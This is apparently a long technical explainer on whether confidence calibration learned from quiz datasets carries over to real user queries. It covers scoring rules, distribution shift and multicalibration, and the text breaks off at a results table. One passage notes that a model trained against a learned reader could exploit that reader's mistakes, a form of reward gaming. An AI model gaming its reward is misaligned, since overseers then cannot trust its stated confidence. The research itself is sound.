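# Does confidence training on question-answering datasets carry over to what people really ask language models?

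## Calibration and the use of stand-in questions

A language model will answer almost any question, and its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. One remedy is to have the model attach a probability to its answer, either as a number ("Canberra, 95%") or in words ("I am fairly sure"). The probability is useful only to the extent that it matches how often the model is right. Statisticians call this match calibration. When a calibrated model gives answers at 70%, 70% of them are correct.

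Developers can train a model to be calibrated by marking each answer right or wrong and then rewarding or penalising the probability the model gave with it. Every training question therefore needs a known answer, so researchers use existing question-and-answer datasets, most of them built from quizzes and exams. People mostly ask language models about other things, and seldom in the form of a quiz question. It is unsettled whether calibration learned from quiz questions carries over to everyday requests, and how far people should rely on the model's stated probabilities depends on the answer.

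Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, explain how such a percentage can help a user decide whether to act on an answer. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains one unit and acting on a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) units, where t is higher when mistakes are more harmful. If the answer is right with probability p, acting is worthwhile only when p is at least t. With t = 0.9, acting on a wrong answer loses nine units. If a model states 95% confidence in answers that are right only 70% of the time, a user who relies on that figure will act on them and lose an average of two units per answer.

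### Measuring stated confidence

Take an invented model that answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The last column adds up to 0.15, which is the expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, with each row weighted by its share of the answers. A perfect score is zero. The distances are absolute, so the model's underconfidence in the 50% row doesn't cancel its overconfidence in the other two. Keeping the signs would give mean confidence minus accuracy, here 76% minus 65%, or 0.11. Real models state many different percentages, so researchers first have to group them into bands, and the ECE varies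 somewhat with the choice of bands.

A reliability diagram plots the same table, with accuracy against stated confidence and one point per band. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The invented model's points rise much too slowly, since its accuracy goes only from 60% to 70% as its confidence goes from 50% to 90%.

A second model gets the same 65 questions right and states 65% confidence every time. All its answers fall in one band, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that such confidence is useless because it doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. If the model answered only 20% of a harder set of questions correctly and still stated 65%, its ECE would be 0.45. So a model that had learned only the average difficulty of its training questions would look perfectly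 calibrated on new questions from the same collection, but would be miscalibrated as soon as the difficulty changed.

The constant model lacks discrimination, and the usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking scores 1. The constant model scores 0.5, which is chance, and the model in the table is only slightly better at 0.55. The AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so a model could halve every percentage it states and keep the same score.

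Proper scoring rules take in both properties at once, and they are what makes training possible. Such a rule scores a single forecast against a single outcome, and its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. If an answer is correct with probability p and the model states s, the expected score is

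$$(s-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest at s = p. At a true 70%, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average and stating 100% costs 0.30. Plenty of natural-looking rules fail this test. One that paid s for a correct answer and charged s for a wrong one would have the expected value s(2p − 1), and a model trained on it would do best to claim 100% whenever its chances were better than even.

The log score, the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. The log penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 0.69 at 50%, while the Brier penalties are 0.98 and 0.25.

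The model in the table has a Brier score of 0.25, and the constant model has 0.23. A third model with the same 65 correct answers might assign 90% confidence to fifty answers, 45 of them correct, and 40% to the other fifty, 20 of them correct. Its ECE is zero, like the constant model's, but its Brier score is 0.165 and its AUROC is 0.77.

### What models state when someone simply asks

Researchers commonly use a short prompt to get a confidence score from a released model. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use the prompt from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions from OpenAI. It gives the question and asks for a best guess and a confidence score between 0% and 100%, in two labelled fields. They find that, with this prompt, models from several families consistently give high confidence scores to wrong answers. Other researchers use close variants of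 the prompt.

How overconfident a model looks depends heavily on what it has to answer. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a mid-2026 model, had to tell AI-made portraits from photographs, its mean confidence was only 0.1 percentage points above its accuracy. (On the same task, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick stated 87.5% confidence and was right 58.3% of the time.) On questions about a folder of financial documents, Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated 98.5% confidence on average but answered 82.9% correctly, even when the folder held only the relevant documents.

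The gap is widest in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), where a stronger version, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, forecast its own success on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3%, for an ECE of 0.513. The model had selected the conjectures itself, keeping those for which it estimated at least a 50% chance of success. Selecting this way tends to collect overestimates, so the gap might be smaller on a random sample of conjectures.

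Sánchez tested five more models alongside GPT-5.6 Sol: Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark 1.2. When the relevant papers were buried among irrelevant ones, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more under the original automatic marking. That marking rejected some correct answers for their wording, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million", and a provisional revised marking lowers the share to about half. The test has only 41 questions and a single author at a company, so the exact share matters less than the fact that confident errors persist under either marking. Results also differed between models. In the easier condition, Claude Fable 5's answers in the top confidence band had a mean confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were correct.

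On some tasks, a model's confidence barely distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models pick out the answer that a seventeen-year-old wrote. On this task, stated confidence was a better indication of which model was answering than of whether the answer was right. The correlation between confidence and correctness was weakly positive for Claude Fable 5 (0.12), indistinguishable from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro (−0.14), whose confidence stayed near 88% throughout.

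Not all models are overconfident, though. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked fifteen models to answer 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions with a letter and a probability. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each had a Brier score of 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer (0.105). Claude Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident on all four types of question. Five of the fifteen models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367. One of the four types consists of supposedly unknowable questions, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Models stated 25% on these questions but were right far more often, so the answer options probably contained clues, which may explain part of the measured underconfidence.

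### Why the training needs an answer key

Asking a model how confident it is takes little effort, but it only elicits the confidence the model already has. Training changes that confidence. In outline, the model answers a question and states a probability that its answer is correct. A program checks the answer against an answer key, and a proper scoring rule turns the probability and the verdict into a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make higher-scoring statements more likely. The scoring rule needs the verdict, so this method requires an answer key. Logs of real conversations lack one because they record what the user asked and what the model replied, but not whether the reply was correct.

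Hence the ready-made collections. Six of them recur in this research.

| Dataset | Contents | Who wrote the questions |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General-knowledge trivia | Trivia enthusiasts |
| Jeopardy | Over 200,000 clues from the American television quiz | The show's writers |
| SciQ | Physics, chemistry and biology exam questions | Crowd workers |
| BioASQ | Biomedical questions | Biomedical experts |
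| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law | Examiners, mostly; students gathered them from practice exams and similar material |
| SimpleQA | 4,326 short factual questions | AI trainers working for OpenAI, who also checked the answers |

All six call for an answer of a few words or a single letter. The people who wrote them generally knew the answer, or had it in front of them, and wanted a question that would test somebody else. People who ask a language model a question usually don't know the answer and want to learn it.

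Errors in an answer key can distort measurements of calibration. Humanity's Last Exam is a collection of very hard academic questions on which developers often report calibration. After *HLE-Verified* (2026) revised the exam's faulty questions and answers, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 points out of 100, and from 74 to 45 on the revised questions alone. Much of the apparent overconfidence on those questions was due to errors in the exam. Training on such a key would penalize a model for being confident in correct answers and teach it to understate its confidence.

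Band and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence in whole paragraphs. Ideally, they would reward the model for the decisions its users make, but they consider both the outcomes of those decisions and a real-world distribution of queries, with related questions and answers, hard to obtain. They instead train on what they call a surrogate distribution, with questions and answers drawn from TriviaQA, and describe such datasets as a proxy for the questions people face in real decisions. One of their suggestions for future work is to "curate a more representative QA dataset", but they do not say what would make a dataset representative or how much calibration a model loses without one.

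### How stand-in questions differ from real ones

The surrogate dataset is the ready-made set, and the target distribution is the real mix of requests, together with the questions that the people who made them later face. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift. Three kinds of shift affect stated confidence in different ways.

Stand-in questions differ from real ones most obviously in subject and difficulty. A trivia collection holds few questions about tax forms, and its facts may be better or worse known than those a user needs. A change in difficulty alone can badly affect calibration, as the invented model that always states 65% illustrates. Real models' calibration also varies widely between datasets. Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-3. ECE ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 on SimpleQA, while the larger models came close to zero on MedQA,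 a set of medical exam questions. Difficulty may not explain the whole contrast, since MedQA also covers a different subject and is multiple choice. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, found that smaller models benefit more from answer options than larger ones do.

Users may ask about the same subjects as a dataset but in a different form. A dataset question is one self-contained sentence, whereas a user may want a paragraph, attach a folder of documents, or propose an answer and ask whether it is right. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models are consistently more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when the same answer is presented as the user's. Calibrating a model only on its own short answers does not train it to judge answers from anyone else.

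Some requests have no single checkable answer. A biography of an engineer may make a dozen claims, some true and some false, and Band and colleagues note that such a text has no single confidence or correctness value. They instead score the probabilities that a reader gives for a related question after studying the text. This works for the biography because related questions with known answers exist for it, but it helps much less when somebody asks whether to accept a job offer.

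A developer can address a gap in subject or difficulty by adding datasets, and a gap in form by rewriting the questions. The existing answer key still works in both cases, but the question about the job offer never had an answer key.

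## Theory: when calibration survives a change of questions

Suppose a training set contains two types of question. Type A makes up 80% of the set, and the model answers 90% of these questions correctly. Type B makes up the other 20%, and the model answers 40% of these correctly. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 80%, so a model that always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated on this set. Now suppose 30% of its users' questions are type A and 70% are type B. Accuracy falls to 55%, but the model still states 80%, so its calibration error is 25 percentage points.

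A different model might state 90% confidence on type A questions and 40% on type B. It is also perfectly calibrated on the training set, and it stays calibrated when the mix of questions changes. A new mix changes how many answers get each confidence level, but 90% of the answers given at 90% confidence are still right, as are 40% of those given at 40%.

| Share of type A | Share of type B | Accuracy | ECE, always stating 80% | ECE, stating 90% on A and 40% on B |
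|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (training) | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 65% | 0.15 | 0 |
| 30% | 70% | 55% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0% | 100% | 40% | 0.40 | 0 |

On the training set, the constant model has a Brier score of 0.16 and the other model 0.12. The difference of 0.04 is the average squared distance between the constant 80% and the true chances of 90% and 40%. So training with a proper scoring rule rewards a model for telling the types apart, if it can. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models learn to do so.

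The example is a case of covariate shift, in which the mix of questions changes but the chance of a correct answer to any given question does not. If a model's confidence equals its true chance of being right on each question, it then stays calibrated on any new mix. Confidence that is right only on average may not stay calibrated, because errors on easy and hard questions that cancel in the training mix may not cancel in a new one.

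Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, show this happening to a classifier on synthetic data. After they recalibrated it on source data, 70–80% of the points in its 70–80% confidence band were positive. On the shifted data, nearly all of them were. They note that a classifier able to learn the true relationship would have been calibrated on both.

### How large the error can become

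Real models fall somewhere between the two in the example, and their confidence on each question is only roughly right. It is possible to put a limit on how much a change of mix can magnify their errors. Let s(x) be the confidence the model states on question x, and p(x) its true chance of being right. The density ratio w(x) is the frequency of x among the target questions divided by its frequency in the training data. To average any quantity over the target, one can average it over the training data with each question multiplied by w(x). If W is the largest value of w, then

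$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[(s-p)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w\,(s-p)^2\big]\le W\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[(s-p)^2\big].$$

The last step works because a squared distance is never negative, so replacing each weight with the largest one cannot lower the total. The same bound holds for the excess log loss, which is the log loss beyond what a perfectly informed forecaster would incur, because it is never negative either.

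In the example, type B is 3.5 times as common in the target as in training, so W is 3.5. The constant model's mean squared distance from the truth is 0.04 in training. In the target, the bound is 0.14 and the actual value is 0.115.

No such bound holds for the ECE alone. The constant model's ECE goes from zero in training to 0.25 on the target, and no multiple of zero is 0.25. But the ECE cannot exceed the square root of the mean squared distance, so a small enough distance in training limits the ECE on the target. To guarantee a target ECE of at most 0.10, the root-mean-square distance between the model's confidence and the truth on the training questions has to be at most about 5 points when W is 3.5, and at most 1 point when W is 100.

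A developer can't measure this distance directly, because each training question shows only whether the model's answer was right, not the probability that it would be. The constant model in the example has a squared distance of 0.04 and a Brier score of 0.16. A model that states 80% on every question, when each has an 80% chance of being answered correctly, gets the same Brier score with a distance of zero.

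The bound is also useless for kinds of question that the training data lacks. Suppose the target is 30% type A, 60% type B and 10% a third type, C, which the model gets right 20% of the time. The density ratio for type C has zero in its denominator, so W is infinite. If the model treats type C like type A and states 90%, accuracy in the 90% band falls to 72.5%, even though confidence on types A and B is still perfectly calibrated. Nobody could have calculated this drop from the training data. The model might instead recognise type C as hard and state 20%, since neural networks do sometimes extrapolate well, but that would depend on how the model generalises, which the bound does not cover.

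Question types that are rare in training are nearly as troublesome. If tax makes up one in a thousand training questions but one in ten user questions, the density ratio for tax questions is 100. A model could be badly wrong about tax with almost no increase in its training loss.

### Reweighting the training data

A developer who knows how the mix will change can adjust the training for it. Pampari and Ermon multiply each training example's loss by its density ratio. Under covariate shift, the weighted average loss on the training data equals the ordinary average loss on the target, if every kind of target input also occurs in training. In the example, type A questions get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and type B questions a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. A model that could state only a single number would then learn to state 55%, which is right for the new mix.

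The weighting makes no difference to a model that can tell the question types apart, since stating 90% for one and 40% for the other gives the lowest expected loss under any positive weights. Reweighting helps when the model, or the formula that adjusts its confidence, is too simple to give the right confidence for every type, because it shifts the errors to the types with less weight.

It also wastes data. The usual formula for the effective sample size is

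$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the example's 1,000 training questions, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares sum to 2,562.5, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,562.5, or about 390 questions (39% of the data). Most of the weight is on the 200 type B questions rather than the 800 of type A. If type B made up only 2% of the training set, each type B question would have a weight of 35 and the effective sample size would fall to about 4% of the data. Pampari and Ermon give a general bound on the variance of the weighted loss, and the bound grows with a measure of how far the target differs from the training data. The simplest form of that measure equals 2.56 in the example, the reciprocal of 39%.

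The density ratio usually has to be estimated. Pampari and Ermon train a second classifier to distinguish training inputs from target inputs and convert its odds into weights. This requires target inputs but no target answers, so a language model developer could use conversation logs.

Their own experiments use image classifiers and adjust the confidence after training. The method worked well when they knew the true weights. They trained a small network to distinguish two classes of image in a 1:4 ratio, then tested it with the ratio reversed. They adjusted its confidence by temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens all of a model's probabilities with a single number. Fitting the scaling without weights left an ECE of 0.124. Fitting it with the true weights reduced the ECE to 0.030, almost as low as the 0.027 from fitting on labelled target data.

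The results with estimated weights were mixed. Pampari and Ermon tried twelve pairings of four image collections (art, clip art, product pictures and photographs). Weighting reduced the error of temperature scaling in six pairings and increased it in the other six. It worked better with Platt scaling, a more flexible adjustment based on logistic regression, reducing the error in eleven pairings and leaving it unchanged in one. On another set of images, however, weighting raised the ECE of Platt scaling from 0.082 to 0.125, while the uncalibrated classifier had an ECE of 0.038. Pampari and Ermon suggest small samples and poor weight estimates as causes, and their simulations support this. When they added enough noise to the true weights, the weighted method did worse than no calibration.

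Weights also calibrate a model for only one mix of questions. The model that learned to state 55% would be miscalibrated again as soon as the mix changed, and the mix of requests to a language model varies between users and from month to month.

### Calibration within many groups

The model that states 90% and 40% needs no weights or forecast of the mix. Its confidence can be wrong for individual questions as long as it matches the model's accuracy on each type. Researchers on algorithmic fairness developed a general form of this condition because they were concerned that a predictor could be calibrated over a whole population and still be systematically wrong about a minority. Their solution, as Deng, Dwork and Zhang (2023) recount in *HappyMap*, was multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group in a large collection of possibly overlapping groups. For questions, the groups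 might include medical questions, questions about dates, and questions longer than twenty words.

In symbols, let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let g(x) be 1 if question x belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. For each group and each confidence level v, multicalibration requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[g(x)\,(Y-s(x))\mid s(x)=v\big]=0.$$

The function g can also take values other than 0 and 1. It then describes a weighted group, in which some questions count more than others. A density ratio is one such function, which is why a fairness condition is relevant to distribution shift.

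In the example, type A questions contribute 0.8 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.08 to the constant model's average of Y − s over the training data, and type B questions contribute 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.8) = −0.08. These cancel, so the model looks calibrated overall. In the target, the two contributions are weighted by 0.375 and 3.5, which gives 0.03 − 0.28 = −0.25, the 25-point error from before. If both contributions were zero, the total would be zero whatever the weights. Every mix of A and B corresponds to some pair of weights, so checking the two groups protects against error in every mix.

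Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, turned this into a general result about statistical estimates. In their motivating case, analysts have medical data from one hospital and want to estimate averages for other hospitals with different patients. The standard method reweights the source data for each target using a propensity score, the probability that a given record comes from the source rather than the target. Kim, Kern and colleagues instead fit a single predictor on the source and average its predictions over each target's unlabelled records. They call the predictor universally adaptable if, on every target, its estimate of the average outcome is at most slightly worse than the estimate from reweighting with the best-fitting propensity score in a chosen class. A multicalibrated predictor achieves this if its groups are rich enough to express the weights those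 propensity scores imply.

For language models, this would let a developer estimate accuracy on real queries without an answer key, by averaging the model's confidence over them. It works only if the relationship between inputs and outcomes is the same in source and target, as under covariate shift, and if changing the weights of the groups can reproduce the shift. Suppose the model always gets half of type A questions right and gets the other half right 80% of the time. A confidence of 90% is correct for type A as a whole, and stays correct if the balance of A and B changes. But if users ask only the harder half of type A, that confidence is 10 points too high, and no check on groups A and B would have caught the error.

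The main text of *Universal adaptability* also uses a weak form of multicalibration, often called multiaccuracy, which requires average confidence to match average accuracy in each group, but not at each confidence level within the group. A model that stated 80% on half of the type A questions and 100% on the other half, and got 90% right in both halves, would pass this test despite an ECE of 0.10 on type A. The weak form is enough for estimating an average, but anyone deciding whether to act on a single answer needs full multicalibration. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) restates the result for full multicalibration. If the groups include the density ratio, a predictor that is multicalibrated on the source stays calibrated on the target.

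A model can acquire the property after its ordinary training. The procedure in *Universal adaptability* searches for a group on which the current predictions are off, corrects the predictions there, and repeats until it finds no more such groups. The search is the hard part. Deng and colleagues treat it as a black box and note that it is at least as hard as agnostic learning, a standard hard problem in learning theory. They extend the procedure to quantities other than probabilities, such as prediction intervals. *Multi-CATE* (2024) extends it to estimates of how a treatment's effect varies between people.

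With finite data, multicalibration can hold only approximately. For that case, *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) bounds the error in the target average by the sum of three terms: the distance between the true density ratio and the nearest function that the groups can express, the error of the corresponding reweighted estimate, and the remaining violation within groups, suitably scaled. A shift that the groups describe almost correctly therefore adds only a little error.

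The scaling can be severe for small groups. Suppose every group's violation is at most 0.01, averaged over the whole training set, and users ask only about a subject that makes up 2% of that set. Dividing 0.01 by 0.02 gives a possible error of 50 percentage points, so the guarantee is practically useless for that subject. Ye and Li prove a similar bound for training data pooled from several sources. Pooling widens the range of questions in the data, but each source still needs groups that can express its difference from the target.

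In Ye and Li's simulations, adding groups and confidence bands improved calibration but could slightly raise the overall prediction error, particularly when the additions split the data into many small cells. They also found that a random forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, was often more accurate overall than a linear model but could still have larger errors within particular groups. So a predictor's accuracy on its training distribution is a poor guide to how well its calibration will carry over to a different one.

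Wu, Cui and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for sufficiently rich groups, a multicalibrated predictor's squared error is close to the lowest possible on every target in a given set. But nobody could use the theorem's figures to certify a model. For a predictor with ten confidence levels, guaranteeing a squared error within 0.3 of the best possible requires a squared calibration error of about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ in every group. Even that guarantee is weaker than what a predictor achieves by always stating 50%, which gives a squared error of 0.25. The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a predictor may do well without meeting it.

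### Groups of questions and answers

For language models, it isn't obvious what the groups should be. Fairness research usually starts from known attributes such as sex or age, but questions don't come with such labels. Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, derive the groups from the text. In their opening example, a model states 80% confidence in each of four question-and-answer pairs. The true chances of being correct are 60% and 70% for the two pairs in the first group, and 90% and 100% for the two in the second. The model is calibrated on average, but a user interested only in the first group gets answers that are right 65% of the time, while one interested only in the second gets answers that are right 95% of the time.

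To form groups, the method uses a small language model called DistilBERT to convert each question and its answer together into a list of 768 numbers. Similar texts get similar numbers. A tree then repeatedly splits the pairs, on one number at a time, into cells of related pairs. Within each cell, the method sorts the pairs into bins by stated confidence and replaces the confidence in each bin with the fraction of its answers that were correct. A variant first fits a statistical model that shares information between cells, so that estimates for cells with few examples also use data from the others. None of this changes the language model being calibrated or its answers.

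The method comes with a guarantee that holds whatever the distribution of questions, as long as new questions come from the same distribution as the calibration set. If every bin holds at least b of the N labelled examples, then with probability at least 1 − α the error in every bin is no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2N/b\alpha)}{2(b-1)}}.$$

Manggala and colleagues recommend about 300 examples per bin for a dataset of 1,000 examples, and about 500 per bin for one of 20,000, to keep the error within 10 points. So 20,000 labelled questions fill at most 40 bins. Each bin holds one group of questions at one confidence level, so five confidence levels leave room for eight groups. Eight groups can capture only coarse differences between trivia and the questions people bring to a chatbot.

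Manggala and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Mistral and Gemma, with five question-answering datasets including TriviaQA, SciQ and MMLU. They measured error using the ECE, averaged over cells as well as confidence levels. For Mistral on MMLU, with one of their two prompts, the original confidence had an error of 0.639. Platt scaling, which ignores the cells, reduced it to 0.258, and the variant that shares information between cells reduced it to 0.149. We would expect the variant to have some advantage, since the competing methods were not built to minimise this measure, but the difference is large. This suggests that a single correction for a whole dataset leaves a good deal of miscalibration within it.

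By the argument from the A/B example, confidence that is calibrated in every cell would stay calibrated if some cells became more common and others rarer. Manggala and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because they split each dataset into parts for calibration and testing, so the mix of questions is the same in both. Their cells also don't overlap, which makes the condition weaker than full multicalibration. When a question falls outside the range of the tree, the method applies the correction it fitted to the whole dataset. Hardly any test questions fell outside the range in their experiments, but real requests might often do so.

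### Where covariate shift fails for language models

All of these results assume that the chance of a correct answer to a given question stays the same. For a language model, whether this holds depends on what counts as the same question.

The theorems need both a stable chance of a correct reply to a given input and an overlap between training and use. A change in the form of the answer removes one or the other, however a developer describes the inputs. For example, a quiz item may ask for the capital of Australia and offer four options, while a user wants a paragraph about the capital. If the inputs are described by the fact they concern, the training data contains the user's question, but the chance of a correct reply differs, since a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and a paragraph gives the model many more ways to go wrong. If each input is described by its full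 text, including the instructions about form, the chance of a correct reply to a given text may well be stable, but the training data contains nothing like the user's text, so the density ratio is infinite.

The standard of correctness may also change. A user who asks for a paragraph may count it as correct only if every claim in it is true. If a paragraph makes ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A model that had learned to state 95% confidence in single facts like these, and stated the same for the whole paragraph, would be overconfident by about 35 percentage points. Rewording the training questions cannot fix this, because the meaning of "correct" has changed. The training answers would have to be graded by the user's standard.

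The context in which people ask a question can also change. Some of it is in the text the model receives, such as earlier messages or attached documents. A change in this context is a change of input, which the theory can handle, at least in principle, if the training data includes similar conversations. Context that the model never sees is a harder problem. Suppose someone asks for the legal drinking age and the model answers 21. If 90% of the people who ask in the training data are American, the answer is right about 90% of the time. If only 30% of the model's users are American, the same answer is right about 30% of the time. Reweighting by the text of the question can't correct for this, since the text is identical.

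Answers that change over time cause the same problem. *QA-Calibration* lists 8 as the correct answer to a sample question about how many years Justin Trudeau has been prime minister. Trudeau left office in 2025, so that answer is now wrong.

Statisticians call a change in the chance itself "concept shift", and Wu, Cui and colleagues name missing variables as one of its causes. They extend multicalibration to concept shift by letting the groups depend on the outcome as well as the input. If the groups include the joint density ratios of inputs and outcomes for all the targets of interest, then no relabelling of the confidence levels could improve the predictor much on any of those targets. But to estimate these ratios, a developer needs outcomes from settings that differ in the way the targets do, and those outcomes are missing for real queries. With some groups of this kind, no predictor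 can be multicalibrated. If the drinking-age question were a group of its own, a single stated confidence would have to be 90% for one population and 30% for the other, and the model could do better only by learning where the user lives.

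## An experiment with paragraph-length answers trained on TriviaQA

The theory offers no guarantee for kinds of question missing from the training data, but a language model may still handle them well. To test this, Band and colleagues used TriviaQA to train Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, to write paragraphs that include probabilities. They then measured its calibration on Jeopardy clues, science exam questions, biomedical questions and biographies.

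### Calibration through a reader's forecasts

A paragraph makes many claims, so Band and colleagues define its calibration by the forecasts a reader makes from it. In their example, a doctor reads a clinical note written by a model and later has to decide which condition the patient has. The doctor uses the note to give each possible condition a probability, say 80% to one and 20% to another. The model is calibrated for this doctor if these forecasts are calibrated. Formally, the reader is a function f that takes a question x and a paragraph z and returns a probability for every possible answer.

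The definition comes in three strengths. The weakest is ordinary calibration, applied only to the answer that the reader thinks most likely:

$$\Pr\big(\text{top answer correct}\mid \text{top probability}=v\big)=v\quad\text{for every }v.$$

An intermediate version requires the same of each possible answer separately. The strongest version requires the whole list of probabilities to match the frequencies. For example, among cases where the reader forecasts 60% A, 30% B and 10% C, the answer must be A in 60% of them, B in 30% and C in 10%.

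This definition turns a problem about text into one about forecasts, which ordinary scoring rules can evaluate. It also makes calibration depend on the reader and the set of questions. The phrase "I am fairly sure" may help a reader who takes it to mean 70% and mislead one who takes it to mean 90%. A false claim doesn't count against the model if no later question concerns it.

A reader's forecasts matter because people act on them. Band and colleagues use a 2021 theorem by Zhao and colleagues that links each strength of calibration to a family of decisions. The weakest version covers a reader who may answer or say "I don't know". A wrong answer carries a loss of 1, a right one carries no loss, and declining carries a loss of c, between 0 and 1. If the forecasts are calibrated, this reader does best to answer whenever the top probability exceeds 1 − c, and can calculate the average loss without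 seeing any outcomes.

The guarantee holds on average over the same questions on which the forecasts are calibrated. It also assumes that, given the question, the answer doesn't depend on the request or the paragraph. Trivia questions satisfy this assumption, but a question such as "What is the diagnosis?" doesn't if the symptoms appear only in the original request.

### From a trivia question to a reward

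Each training example starts with a question and answer from TriviaQA. Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic, rewrites the question as a request beginning "Write a paragraph about". One request is about the classic book in which a boy hides in an apple barrel on a ship, and the answer is *Treasure Island*.

Llama 2 doesn't normally attach probabilities to its claims, so the first stage of training teaches it to. With eight fact-checked examples in its prompt, the model writes eight paragraphs for each request. Claude then merges them into one and gives each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs named *Treasure Island*, the summary should give it a confidence of about 75%. The researchers fine-tune Llama 2 on 10,000 pairs of requests and summaries to produce such a paragraph in one attempt.

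The summaries measure how consistent the model is, which can differ greatly from how often it is right. Band and colleagues give an example summary for a request about the band that sang "No Distance Left to Run". It assigns 90% to Alt-J and 5% to Blur, the correct answer.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning and is the first to use the answer key. The model writes a paragraph, a reader uses it to forecast the answer to the original trivia question, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. Asking people or Claude for every forecast would be slow and expensive, so the researchers trained two small networks, together called a surrogate reader, to imitate Claude's forecasts on 20,000 TriviaQA questions. One network lists the candidate answers in the paragraph, and the other gives each a probability. The surrogate should rely on the paragraph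 alone, since a reader who already knew the answer would give any paragraph a high reward.

For the apple-barrel request, the finished model gave *Treasure Island* 75%, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5%, and any other book 5%. *Treasure Island* is correct, so the model's log score would be −0.29 if a reader copied these probabilities. The score would have been −1.90 if the correct answer had been *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. An answer missing from the model's paragraph has a probability of zero and a log score of minus infinity, so the researchers set a minimum probability of 0.0001, which scores about −9.2.

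The second network rates each candidate answer separately, so its probabilities need not add up to 100%. Under the log score alone, a paragraph that led it to give 95% to each of three rival answers would score well whichever was right. To prevent this, the training subtracts λ times the distance between the total and 1, with λ set to 5. In this example the probabilities add up to 2.85, so the penalty is 9.25. Any λ above 1 is enough, because scaling the probabilities up to a total of Z adds log Z to the score and subtracts λ(Z − 1), and log Z is never more than Z − 1.

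A further penalty, the KL penalty, applies when the model drifts away from its fine-tuned version. It limits how far the model can go in exploiting the surrogate reader's mistakes. The full objective is the average of

$$\log \tilde f(x,z)_y-\lambda\,\Big|1-\sum_{y'}\tilde f(x,z)_{y'}\Big|-\beta\log\frac{\pi(z\mid q)}{\pi_0(z\mid q)},$$

where q is the request, y the correct answer, f̃ the surrogate reader, π the model in training and π₀ the fine-tuned model. The weight β is 0.1. This stage used another 40,000 TriviaQA questions. From the five saved versions with the highest rewards, the researchers kept the one with the lowest ECE on held-out TriviaQA questions.

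A model can raise its log score by answering more questions correctly or by giving better probabilities, so the training may also change accuracy.

### Results on five test sets

The main comparison is with a model that the researchers trained for factuality. It is also Llama 2 7B, trained on the same portions of TriviaQA, but its reward depended only on whether the paragraph contained the correct answer, and it writes everything as fact.

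Claude acted as the reader for the four question sets and was told to ignore its own knowledge. The models also wrote biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia articles, and Claude judged every factual claim in them.

| Test set | Accuracy, calibration-trained | Accuracy, factuality baseline | ECE, calibration-trained | ECE, factuality baseline |
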